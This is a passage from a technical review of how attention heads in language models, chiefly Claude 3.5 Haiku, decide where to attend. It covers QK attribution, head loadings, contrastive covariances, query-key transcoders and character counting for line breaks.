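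Luger and colleagues examined the head on several kinds of text, including a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case the OV circuit copied content from the attended token. The QK circuit matched two features, one for content the model had marked as relevant and one indicating that the model was about to produce such content. Answering multiple-choice questions seems to be one instance of a more general behaviour, which is to identify content that is about to recur and copy it.

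Completely different features are active in each case. For example, the query feature for multiple choice never occurs with the key feature for sentiment. This makes it hard to tell whether the head has one behaviour or many that follow the same template.

The researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up close to it after the same multiplication. The nearest ones also marked relevant content, but in a wider range of contexts. These features are almost at right angles in the residual stream, but the key matrix can bring them together because it discards most directions. For example, $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 3)$ have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, but a matrix that keeps just the first coordinate makes them identical. The same thing happened on the query side. When they repeated the test with a year feature in the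 line-width head, its nearest neighbours were all about years.

This suggests that the answer-selection head treats many kinds of relevance as the same thing. Luger and colleagues think it probably has a single behaviour, but they have checked only a handful of examples. Their description of that behaviour is also too imprecise to test on new text, because almost any example could seem to fit "relevant content".

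### A head that attends to the item that doesn't belong

Another middle-layer head attends mostly among places, people and teams, but in the examples its attention didn't match how closely they are associated. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", although he is better known for playing for the Nets. In sentences that Luger and colleagues wrote themselves, it attended more from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, than to Modrić, who did.

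They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one of the five was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If attention were unrelated to the cities' countries, this would have happened in about 20% of them.

Luger and colleagues computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities were slightly similar, at +0.17, so the query and key matrices reverse the sign of the similarity.

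The head lowers the scores of the matching cities, and the softmax shifts attention from them to the remaining tokens. The head therefore doesn't need to detect that a city is foreign. If four matching cities each scored −2, the foreign one scored 0 and there were no other tokens, the foreign city would receive 65% of the attention and each matching city about 9%.

On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and in others all the places came from the same region. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". QK attribution showed that "a" carried a feature for Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written the feature at "a". This is key composition, which can't be detected from the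 tokens alone.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the country. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. These results fit the idea that the head avoids pairs that belong together, but something besides the mismatch must have made the attention from "Ivory" unusually strong. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does with places. Their experiments also cover only where the head reads, so what it writes and how the model uses that output remain unclear.

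### Labelling a head's singular vectors separately

If one head can have several behaviours, a single name for it will mislead. One alternative is to label each singular vector of its matrices. The singular vectors of $W_{QK}$ form the channels that ACC++ traces, and each channel's singular value sets its strength. Those of $W_{OV}$ are directions that the head reads and directions that it writes.

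Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used this approach on name-mover 9.6 in GPT-2 small in *Beyond Components*. The head's 7th direction, ranked by singular value, separated names from words for actions, with positive values for "Jerry" and "Mary" and negative ones for "went" and "gave". The 28th was strongest on names, often more so at the first mention than at later ones, and the 1st responded almost entirely to the first token of the text. They selected these directions by training a mask to reproduce the model's behaviour with as few directions as possible. Keeping only about 9% of the directions in the model lowered its accuracy on their version of the indirect-object task from 79% to 70%. They acknowledge that they haven't shown what each direction causes.

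In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose labelling singular vectors automatically. They took the top three from each set of directions in all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. A language model read the 16 passages where a direction was strongest and wrote a description. They scored the description by how well it distinguished 8 passages where the direction was active from 20 random ones.

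In head 25 of layer 11, the second query direction was labeled as relating to festivals such as Christmas, and the matching key direction as relating to months, holidays and seasonal events. In one text, the head attended from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and this attention weakened when Cho and colleagues set the singular value of this pair of directions to zero. The head's first pair had labels about places and abbreviations, so the name "Halloween head" would leave out part of what was found.

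The ablation is important because the labels alone are weak evidence. Cho and colleagues note that automatic methods can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions. Many of the singular vectors also scored zero, and one vector may combine several features or capture only part of one. Because Llama models use rotary position encoding, a decomposition of $W_Q^\top W_K$ describes a head's preferences only at distance zero.

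Choosing the top three directions is another weakness. When Franco and colleagues split up attention scores in Pythia-160M, the largest contributions often came from vectors with some of the smallest singular values. Two of the three directions that Ahmad and colleagues described in head 9.6 were also outside the top three.

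## Why a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends where it does

To explain a particular answer, researchers need to know more than what a head usually does. They need to know which heads carried the relevant information on that prompt, and why those heads attended to one token and not another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a way to answer both questions and try it on short prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built the method to fill a gap in attribution graphs, an earlier Anthropic method for tracing how a model arrives at an answer.

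### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Most of its nodes are features active somewhere in the prompt, and each edge shows how much one node raises or lowers another. Researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders to get features for them. They keep the model's own attention layers but freeze the attention patterns, so one feature's effect on another becomes a fixed number.

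Freezing the attention patterns also removes everything that determined where the heads attended. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had made the same simplification in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, where they traced what heads move but took their attention scores as given. Comparing the replacement model with the original doesn't reveal this omission. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the two match exactly on the prompt being studied, because "error nodes" supply whatever the transcoders miss.

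The first example in Kamath and colleagues' paper is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" token to the output "Sally". This shows that the model copied the name, but the graph doesn't show why it read from that token instead of "visiting" or "sad". The graph also doesn't identify the heads involved, because each edge sums their effects. On many prompts, these are the main things a researcher wants to know.

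### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

QK attribution relies on the score being bilinear. An SAE approximates the residual vector at each position as a constant plus a few active features. If the approximation error is kept as a term of its own, the sum is exact:

$$x_d = b + e_d + \sum_i a_i f_i, \qquad x_s = b + e_s + \sum_j a'_j f_j$$

Here $b$ is the SAE's constant vector, $e_d$ and $e_s$ are the errors at the destination and the source, and $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions. Substituting both sums into $x_d^\top W_{QK}\, x_s$ and multiplying out gives

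$$\text{score}_{ds} = \sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\, f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j + \sum_j a'_j\,(b+e_d)^\top W_{QK} f_j + \sum_i a_i\, f_i^\top W_{QK}(b+e_s) + (b+e_d)^\top W_{QK}(b+e_s)$$

The first sum has one term for each pair of features, one at the destination (the query side) and one at the source (the key side). The other terms involve the constant or an error on at least one side. Kamath and colleagues sort all the terms by size and read the largest ones with their feature descriptions side by side.

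Suppose two features are active on each side. On the query side, "the current token is Mary" has strength 2 and "name of an aunt or uncle" has strength 1. On the key side, "the token after Mary" has strength 3 and "name of an aunt or uncle" has strength 2. Let the values of $f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j$ be

| Query feature | Key: "the token after Mary" | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "the current token is Mary" | 0.5 | 0.05 |
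| "name of an aunt or uncle" | −0.1 | 1.0 |

Multiplying each entry by the strengths of its two features gives contributions of 3.0 and 0.2 in the first row and −0.3 and 2.0 in the second. They add up to 4.9. If the head's actual score is 5.5, the remaining 0.6 comes from the constant and error terms. Researchers can also use the table to predict the result of an intervention. Removing "the token after Mary" from the key would eliminate the contributions of 3.0 and −0.3, lowering the score from 5.5 to 2.8.

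In real models, the feature vectors first have to go through a linear version of any normalisation step. With rotary position encoding, each contribution would depend on both the content of the two tokens and the distance between them.

Before researchers used this method on Claude, *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used it to split attention scores into feature pairs in Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers had also applied it to the indirect-object task, where earlier work had identified the important heads by hand, but no such list of heads exists for a new prompt in a large model.

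### Finding the heads that carried the information

In an attribution graph built from transcoders, an edge can connect two features that are many layers apart. Information can travel between them through heads in several of the layers in between, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of those layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can cross each layer in 13 ways, either through one of the heads or by staying in the residual stream. Ten layers therefore give about 138 billion routes, too many to measure one at a time.

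Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. No edge can then pass through more than one head in a row, though several heads in the same layer can still share it. The part of the edge that goes through head $h$ is its head loading:

$$\text{loading}_h = A^h_{ds}\; a\, c\;\, g^\top W^h_{OV} f$$

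The source feature has direction $f$ and strength $a$, and the target feature, one layer later, has direction $g$ and strength $c$. The rest of the edge comes from the MLP and the residual stream.

A head with a strong attention weight can still have a small loading. Let $a = 2$ and $c = 1$. A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the source, with $g^\top W_{OV} f = 0.1$, has a loading of 0.18. A second head puts only 0.3 of its attention there, but its OV circuit turns $f$ into $g$ more strongly, with $g^\top W_{OV} f = 1$, so its loading is 0.6. The second head accounts for 77% of their combined loading, so its score is the one to split into feature pairs.

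Kamath and colleagues also tried keeping the transcoders and adding SAEs on the attention outputs, and tried replacing the attention layer with multi-token transcoders. In both cases errors built up across layers until the error nodes dominated the graphs. Using SAEs at every layer has a drawback too, because SAEs don't make the path through an MLP linear as transcoders do. Edges through MLPs therefore rely on gradients, and may hold only for the prompt at hand or be hard to interpret at all.

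### "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt Mary Sue"

A few heads carried the information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". The feature pairs behind their attention scores fell into two groups. One group raised attention to names of any kind, and the other to names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. The OV circuits still received the unaltered "Sally". After this change, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The features were therefore necessary for these heads to find the right token.

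"Sally" can only have a feature about the preceding word if something has moved information there from that word. In the textbook induction circuit, a previous-token head does this, whatever the two tokens are. In Claude, nearly all the strong edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" went through one small set of heads, and most of them turned an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature. These heads' attention scores came mainly from a pair of features, one for first names on the query side and one for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

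A match between names and titles can't fully explain where the head attends. In a text with several titled names, each name should attend to the nearest title, and the match alone doesn't favour nearer titles. Distance presumably matters too, but the researchers left it out of their analysis.

They then changed "Sally" to "Mary Sue" and ended the prompt at "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The two pairs on the diagonal of the table above come from this prompt, although the numbers are invented. A "Mary" feature at the current token matched a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", as in ordinary induction. Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak.

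The weak cross terms show that the head makes two different matches. The table has rank at least 2. It would have rank 1 if the head used a single property on each side, such as "is a name", because every query feature would then respond to the key features in the same proportions. There were also several smaller interactions, including one between the constant on the query side and name features on the key side, which gives these heads a general tendency to attend to names.

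### Opposites in French

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("big"). The earlier attribution graph for this prompt had edges from "small" features to "large" features. Anthropic's researchers had guessed that some heads reverse the meaning of the features they move, but they couldn't check this or explain why such heads attended to "petit" ("small").

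Head loadings showed that a limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". "Opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side both contributed to these heads' attention. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features, the model predicted "grand" much less and began to predict "petit" or similar words, such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

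This is good evidence that the request for an opposite affects where the heads attend. The evidence that the heads reverse the meaning is less direct. Their OV circuits connect "small" to "large", but one pair of words isn't enough to tell whether they would also connect "hot" to "cold".

### How the model picks the right option

Attending to the right token is harder in a multiple-choice question, because which token is right depends on facts outside the prompt. One example was a question about when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered "B". The earlier graph again had little more than an edge from the letter "B" to the output "B".

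Kamath and colleagues had a more detailed hypothesis. An earlier head copies "B" to the token "1945", where a "correct answer" feature is also active. At the end of the prompt, a later head attends to "1945" because of that feature and copies the "B" information, which then leads other heads to attend to the letter itself.

The scores of the heads that carried these edges fit the hypothesis. "Correct answer" features on the key side interacted with the constant on the query side, so the heads tend to favour correct answers in any context. The "correct answer" features also interacted with query-side features that mark the need for a multiple-choice answer, which strengthened this tendency.

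The researchers intervened by weakening the "correct answer" features on the tokens from "1945" up to the content of the next option. In other runs, they also strengthened these features on the tokens of option A or option C. The resulting changes in the model's answer supported the proposed mechanism. Luger and colleagues later found that the head most closely associated with this behaviour does much the same with relevant content in other kinds of text.

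Wong, Nouwen and Gatt also found signs of a similar process, without using feature dictionaries. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, they trained simple classifiers on language models' internal vectors. The vectors at the line breaks after each option often contained information about whether that option was correct. The classifiers could also identify the winning option's position right after the last option, before the model had to produce a letter.

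Less is known about how the "correct answer" feature arises. In Claude's graph, it depends on a feature for 1945 as the end of the war and on features from the question. The error nodes obscure how information moves between the tokens involved, so the account explains how the model selects an answer it has already marked as correct, but gives only limited evidence of how the model recognises a correct answer.

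### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues saw no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the stated one, although they had expected to.

The researchers traced "Yes" back to a "correct answer" feature, and from there to a feature for plausible properties of things. They traced "No" back to a feature for false statements about equalities, and from there to one for discordant statements. The "plausible" and "discordant" features both received strong input from "banana", but mostly from generic noun features. The differences between the two prompts didn't explain why one led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant".

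The difference was in the heads. One set, the concordance heads, carried the edges in the yellow prompt, and another set, the discordance heads, carried them in the red one. Both attended from the colour to "banana". Their scores depended on the same pairs of features with opposite signs:

| Pair of features | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow" query with "banana" key | raises the score | lowers the score |
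| "red" query with "banana" key | lowers the score | raises the score |

When the concordance heads attend to the noun, their OV circuit turns its features into "plausible property" features, while that of the discordance heads turns them into "discordant statement" features. Much of the model's judgement about the colour therefore depends on which heads attend to "banana". A graph with frozen attention patterns and no information about heads would not show this.

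To check this, the researchers used the yellow prompt and changed only the query-side input to these heads, weakening one "yellow" feature and strengthening one "red" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also changed the answer, though scaling several together worked better.

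Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement. All of these checks would have to pass for the model to accept the statement, while one clear mismatch would be enough to reject it. They compare this to a person who can tell that 24 × 4 isn't 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication. They haven't identified which aspects the individual heads check.

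The same heads responded to arithmetic. With "18+5=23?", they attended from "23" to the second number being added, and the concordance heads attended more strongly when that number was 5 than when it was 6. The important query-side feature represented numbers separated by intervals of 5. It raised the concordance heads' score when paired with a "5" feature and lowered it when paired with a "6" feature. It had the opposite effect on the discordance heads. Here too there was no clear sign that the model first computed 18 + 5. It seems to have detected that 18 and 23 are five apart and compared this difference with the 5 in the prompt.

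The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the feature dictionary. They are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads, so concordance heads tend to give a high score when the two tokens have something in common, and discordance heads when they don't. The head that attended to the foreign city in a list had a similar reversal, but nobody has shown that it contributes to judging whether a statement is true. It is also unclear what range of properties the concordance and discordance heads can compare.

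### What the feature pairs don't explain

A head's attention weights depend on the scores of all the positions it can attend to, but QK attribution explains the score of one position at a time. Suppose positive pairs give options A, B and C a score of 5 each, and negative pairs then lower A and C by 3. If there are no other tokens, B receives 91% of the attention. Listing the pairs at B would not show why it stands out, because the cause is the negative pairs at A and C. The difference between two scores is also bilinear, so researchers can split it into pairs once they have chosen a position to compare against. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the comparisons that matter and look for such effects by hand.

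Negative pairs can determine where a head attends. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each. It answered all of them correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when an added sentence gave the question a harmful purpose. The "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option in 93% of cases, and its usual pairs still raised that option's score. But refusal features on the query side interacted negatively with features for harmful content on the key side, so the two options received similar scores. In a typical head of this kind, the main negative pair was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. This comparison is useful because one pair will always rank first in a long list, even if its interaction isn't unusually strong.

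The number of heads involved also makes attention hard to explain. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change the keys of many heads at once. They suspect self-repair, in which a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. Freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads supports this, because they then needed to change fewer than half as many. A head with a large loading may therefore be one of several that could have carried the same information.

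The error terms have a size but no description. They obscured how the model recognised 1945 as correct, and in the later multiple-choice study they interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers couldn't characterise. There are also many terms that do have descriptions. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, one head has 10,000 feature pairs, and a summary such as "looks for the names of aunts" describes only the largest.

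All of these cases come from one model, and mostly from single prompts. A head that distinguishes yellow from red bananas may do other things on other prompts, and Kamath and colleagues say their names for heads apply only to the prompts they studied. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights, but they can look at similar graphs for an open model, Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers these graphs, using a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, and lists the strongest feature pairs behind an attention step.

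### Splitting the score without an SAE

SAEs are trained to reconstruct the residual stream, but a given head doesn't use most of it. Other methods are designed to find the parts of queries and keys that affect attention. One of these, used to trace the indirect-object circuit, finds singular-vector channels from the weights alone.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that a person has chosen, such as the category of a word. For each query they collect two keys, one that matches it on this property and one that doesn't, and keep everything else the same. They multiply each query by each key as $q k^\top$, average over many examples, and subtract:

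$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{mismatch}\big]$$

Suppose a property takes only the values 1 and −1 and appears along direction $u$ in queries and $v$ in keys. A match contributes $uv^\top$ on average and a mismatch contributes $-uv^\top$. Other properties contribute equally to both averages, so they cancel in the difference, leaving $\Delta C = 2uv^\top$. A singular value decomposition then recovers $u$ and $v$. A property that takes up several dimensions produces several large singular values, and Lee and colleagues count how many it takes to capture 99% of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

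Lee and colleagues tested the method on a single attention head with a task whose answer they knew. The head received 16 vectors, each with a label and the values of two hidden properties, and had to find the one whose properties matched the query. When the head had more dimensions than the two properties needed together, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each property. To test how the directions it found affected attention, they took the target's key and another key and swapped the parts that lay along these directions. Over 51,200 test cases, swapping the parts for both properties moved all the attention from the target to the other position, as expected. Swapping along random directions moved much less attention.

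When the head had too few dimensions, it stored the two properties in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered their true sizes. Even when the head had enough dimensions, it split each property into independent components, so what the researchers had defined as one feature was represented as several. Contrastive covariance also leaves any property that researchers don't test for in the unexplained part of the score, though it does measure the size of that part. It needs no trained dictionary, so it is easy to apply to existing models. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, Lee and colleagues found directions for the categories of words in a list and for binding, the information about which items in a text belong together.

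#### Paired features for queries and keys

Anthropic had tried to learn such features automatically. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from 2025, call their approach QK diagonalization. One encoder turns a head's query into a list of feature strengths $\alpha_i$, and a second encoder turns the key into another list, $\beta_i$. Each query feature may interact only with the key feature that has the same number:

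$$\text{score}_{ds} \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(q_d)\, \beta_i(k_s)$$

In the invented "Mary" table, this would allow the two entries on the diagonal and rule out the cross terms. An explanation with 20 active features on each side would then have at most 20 terms instead of 400. Training rewards features that reproduce the head's attention pattern after the softmax and penalises having many features active at once.

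Jermyn and colleagues struggled to make the simplest version match the real attention patterns without using so many features that the explanation was no longer useful. In almost every variant, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the match. The others were inactive or cancelled each other out, and adding more didn't help. The researchers suspected that the format was too restrictive, since each feature contributed only the product of two numbers, and moved on to features with several dimensions.

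Some of the induction features matched surnames, some matched syllables in words beginning with C or K, and others matched words for directions. These fit the looser kinds of induction in the "Aunt Sally" example and the rhyming head. Here, researchers found them with a method that learned its features from queries and keys.

#### Query-key transcoders

Query-key transcoders drop the requirement that features come in fixed pairs. *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary* explains why they are trained on the attention pattern rather than directly on the queries and keys. Much of the variation in attention scores is among positions that score too low to matter. If the best position scores 5, it hardly matters whether another scores −5 or −10, because its weight is tiny either way. A dictionary that had to reproduce the scores exactly would use some of its capacity on these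 differences.

nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, trained a pair of these transcoders for every layer of GPT-2. One produces query features from the residual stream at each token, and the other produces key features. Around 10 to 20 features of each kind are active per token, fewer in early layers than in late ones. All the heads in a layer share these features, but each feature has a separate output vector for each head. For head $h$,

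$$\hat q_d = b_Q^h + \sum_i a_i\, u_i^h, \qquad \hat k_s = b_K^h + \sum_j a'_j\, w_j^h, \qquad \text{score}_{ds} \approx \frac{\hat q_d \cdot \hat k_s}{8}$$

The 8 is the usual $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ for a head dimension of 64. Multiplying out gives a list of feature pairs like the one from QK attribution, with 100 to 400 entries for a pair of tokens, plus the constant terms. Any query feature can interact with any key feature, which makes the list longer than QK diagonalization would allow but lets the format represent more kinds of match. Because training compares whole attention patterns, competition between positions affects which features the transcoders learn, even though each pair contributes to only one score.

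nuppal aims to replace every part of GPT-2, using further transcoders for the values and the MLPs, and trace a behaviour through the replacement. An imperfect attention pattern does more harm in such a model than in QK attribution, because if a replacement head attends to the wrong token, every later layer receives the wrong information. QK attribution keeps the original scores and puts whatever it can't describe into an error term.

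## How attention heads count characters to break lines

Emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of a fixed width. To predict the line breaks in such text, a model has to determine whether the next word still fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The analysis starts from feature pairs like those in the "Aunt Sally" example but arrives at a simpler description, in which a head compares two numbers by rotating one of them.

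A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only tokens, without their lengths in characters. In the main example, the text wraps at 50 characters, the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word is "aluminum". The line has 42 characters, and adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

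The model also has to infer the line width from the earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

### Why the count lies on a curve

After layer 1, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream) predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Although the probe uses only one direction, the model's representation of the count spans several. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. The 150 points formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance.

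Ten features cover this curve, each active over a range of counts. At "called", for example, two features are active, one for roughly 35–55 characters and another for 45–65. The ranges get wider at higher counts. The representation is somewhat imprecise, since probes trained to pick the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters.

The curve keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant ones distinct while using only a few dimensions. A single direction would store 150 counts poorly. If they were evenly spaced, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and normalisation would remove much of that difference. A separate direction for each count would take 150 dimensions. It would also make 42 no more similar to 43 than to 120, so a small error in the count would do as much harm as a large one.

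Fitting the curve into so few dimensions has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As two counts move apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. The researchers saw the same pattern when they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. Ringing may therefore result from the small number of dimensions and need not have a function.

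Similar curves are common for ordered quantities. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives them from how often words occur together. If the co-occurrence of two items, such as two years, depends only on the distance between them, the principal components of the items' vectors are sine waves. This derivation doesn't directly explain the curve for character counts, because those counts aren't words in the text.

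### How early heads add up token lengths

The model's embeddings encode each token's length, and attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a character count. Gurnee and colleagues left MLPs out of this part of the analysis because the heads affected the count about four times as much as the MLPs did.

They first describe how one head could count on its own. Suppose it gives 5% of its attention to each token since the last line break and the rest to the break. For each token, it writes a vector along one fixed direction, with a length proportional to the token's character count. It writes nothing for the break. After tokens of 7, 5 and 7 characters, the output is $0.05 \times 19 = 0.95$ times that direction. This works for at most 20 tokens, because by then no attention is left for the break. The outputs for different counts also lie on a straight line, not a curve.

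Each of the real heads computes part of the count. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in layer 0 attends only to the line break, and its output favours counts from 5 to 20 and suppresses counts from 30 to 80. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the break, about eight tokens have passed, so its output favours a count of about 40. The head then adjusts this estimate for the length of the tokens it attends to. Tokens shorter than four characters shift the estimate towards 10–35, and tokens of five or more characters shift it upwards.

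Other heads work similarly but stop attending to the line break earlier or later. Each head in layer 0 writes almost along a single direction, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added together. The summed outputs give a first estimate of the character count, which heads in layer 1 refine using the token lengths. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across both layers reach 0.97.

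The model seems to measure line width in a similar way, storing at each line break the number of characters since the previous one. It uses some different heads for this, and Luger and colleagues found that one of them also joins up split years and words. Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the largest width, or an average weighted towards recent lines.

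### Testing a difference by rotation

To detect that a line is nearly full, a later head has to compare the count at the current token with the width stored at the line break. In a simple version of this, each number is a point on a circle, at an angle of $\theta$ per character:

$$u(n) = (\cos n\theta,\ \sin n\theta)$$

Let the query side hold $u(i)$ for a count of $i$, and the key side $u(k)$ for a width of $k$. If $W_{QK}$ is a rotation $R_{-m}$ that turns the width back by $m$ characters, the score is

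$$u(i)^\top R_{-m}\, u(k) = \cos\big((k - i - m)\,\theta\big)$$

The score is largest when exactly $m$ characters remain. With $m = 8$, a count of 42 and a width of 50 give the highest possible score, as do a count of 92 and a width of 100. The algebra is the same as in rotary position encoding, but here the model learns the rotation during training, and the angles represent characters instead of token positions.

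This test wouldn't work if the count and the width were each a single number. The score would contain their product, so for a given count it would rise or fall steadily as the width increased and could never peak at a chosen difference.

One slow circle gives only a broad peak. At 2° per character, being 5 characters away from the best distance lowers the score by less than 2%. A second circle that turns faster makes the peak sharper, as this invented example with $m = 8$ shows:

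| Characters remaining | Circle at 2° per character | Circle at 10° per character | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.72 | −0.77 | −0.02 |
| 44 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The last row shows ringing, since the score rises again far from the right distance. Each circle takes two dimensions, so six dimensions can hold three circles. The curve in Claude isn't an exact combination of circles, partly because the precision falls at higher counts, but sine and cosine waves come close. They explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. This closeness matters because a linear map can slide every point on a combination of circles along by the same amount, which is impossible for many other curves.

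Gurnee and colleagues call the heads that make this comparison boundary heads. They trained one set of probes for the count and another for the line width, then compared the two. In the residual stream, each count probe was most similar to the width probe for the same number, but the cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After they multiplied the count probes by a boundary head's $W_Q$ and the width probes by its $W_K$, the best matches had a cosine similarity of almost 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

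QK attribution first suggested this comparison. The strongest pair was a query feature for a current count of 35–50 characters and a key feature for a previous line of 40–60 characters. A long table of such pairs could describe the head, but it would obscure the simple rule behind them. The features still helped the researchers find that rule. They had first tried probes and patching without the features and made little progress, partly because they didn't know to treat the count and the width as separate quantities.

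#### Why the model needs several boundary heads

A single head can give the same score to two different character counts, one on each side of its peak. In the rotation example, 5 and 11 remaining characters give the same score because both are 3 away from the peak at 8. A second head with its peak at 14 could tell them apart.

Claude's boundary heads come in sets of about three, with different offsets. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, and its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies almost along one line, but their sum is a two-dimensional curve on which the counts of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Studying only one of these heads would therefore give an incomplete account of how the model estimates the remaining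 space, and other behaviours may not be visible in any single head.

### Comparing the space with the next word

The boundary heads act about a third of the way through the model and don't take the next word into account. Later features combine the boundary heads' output with information about the next word. In the "aluminum" prompt, the most influential feature is active when the next word would make the line too long. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature that is active when the model is about to write "aluminum" and a feature that the boundary heads activate.

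Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next token occupy almost perpendicular parts of the residual stream. This makes the comparison easy. If $r$ characters remain and the next token has $l$, and the model stores them along perpendicular unit vectors $a$ and $b$, then

$$(a - b)\cdot(r\,a + l\,b) = r - l$$

The next word fits on the line if the number of characters remaining minus the word's length, including its leading space, is zero or more. With 8 characters remaining, " tin" fits because $8 - 4 = 4$, but " aluminum" does not because $8 - 9 = -1$.

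Gurnee and colleagues found a dividing plane of this kind from average vectors and tested it on real text. It reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that if you pick one random position before a line break and one elsewhere, the plane ranks the first as more likely to precede a break 91% of the time. Some errors come from the model's prediction of the next word, and some from reducing the decision to three dimensions. The plane also accounts for only the next token, but many words have several, and the researchers don't know how the model handles those.

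### Changing the count and misleading it

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions of the curve from the residual stream at one early layer. The loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. Removing the same number of random directions had no such effect.

They also changed the count without changing the text. In the "aluminum" prompt, they replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count $c$:

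$$x \leftarrow x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

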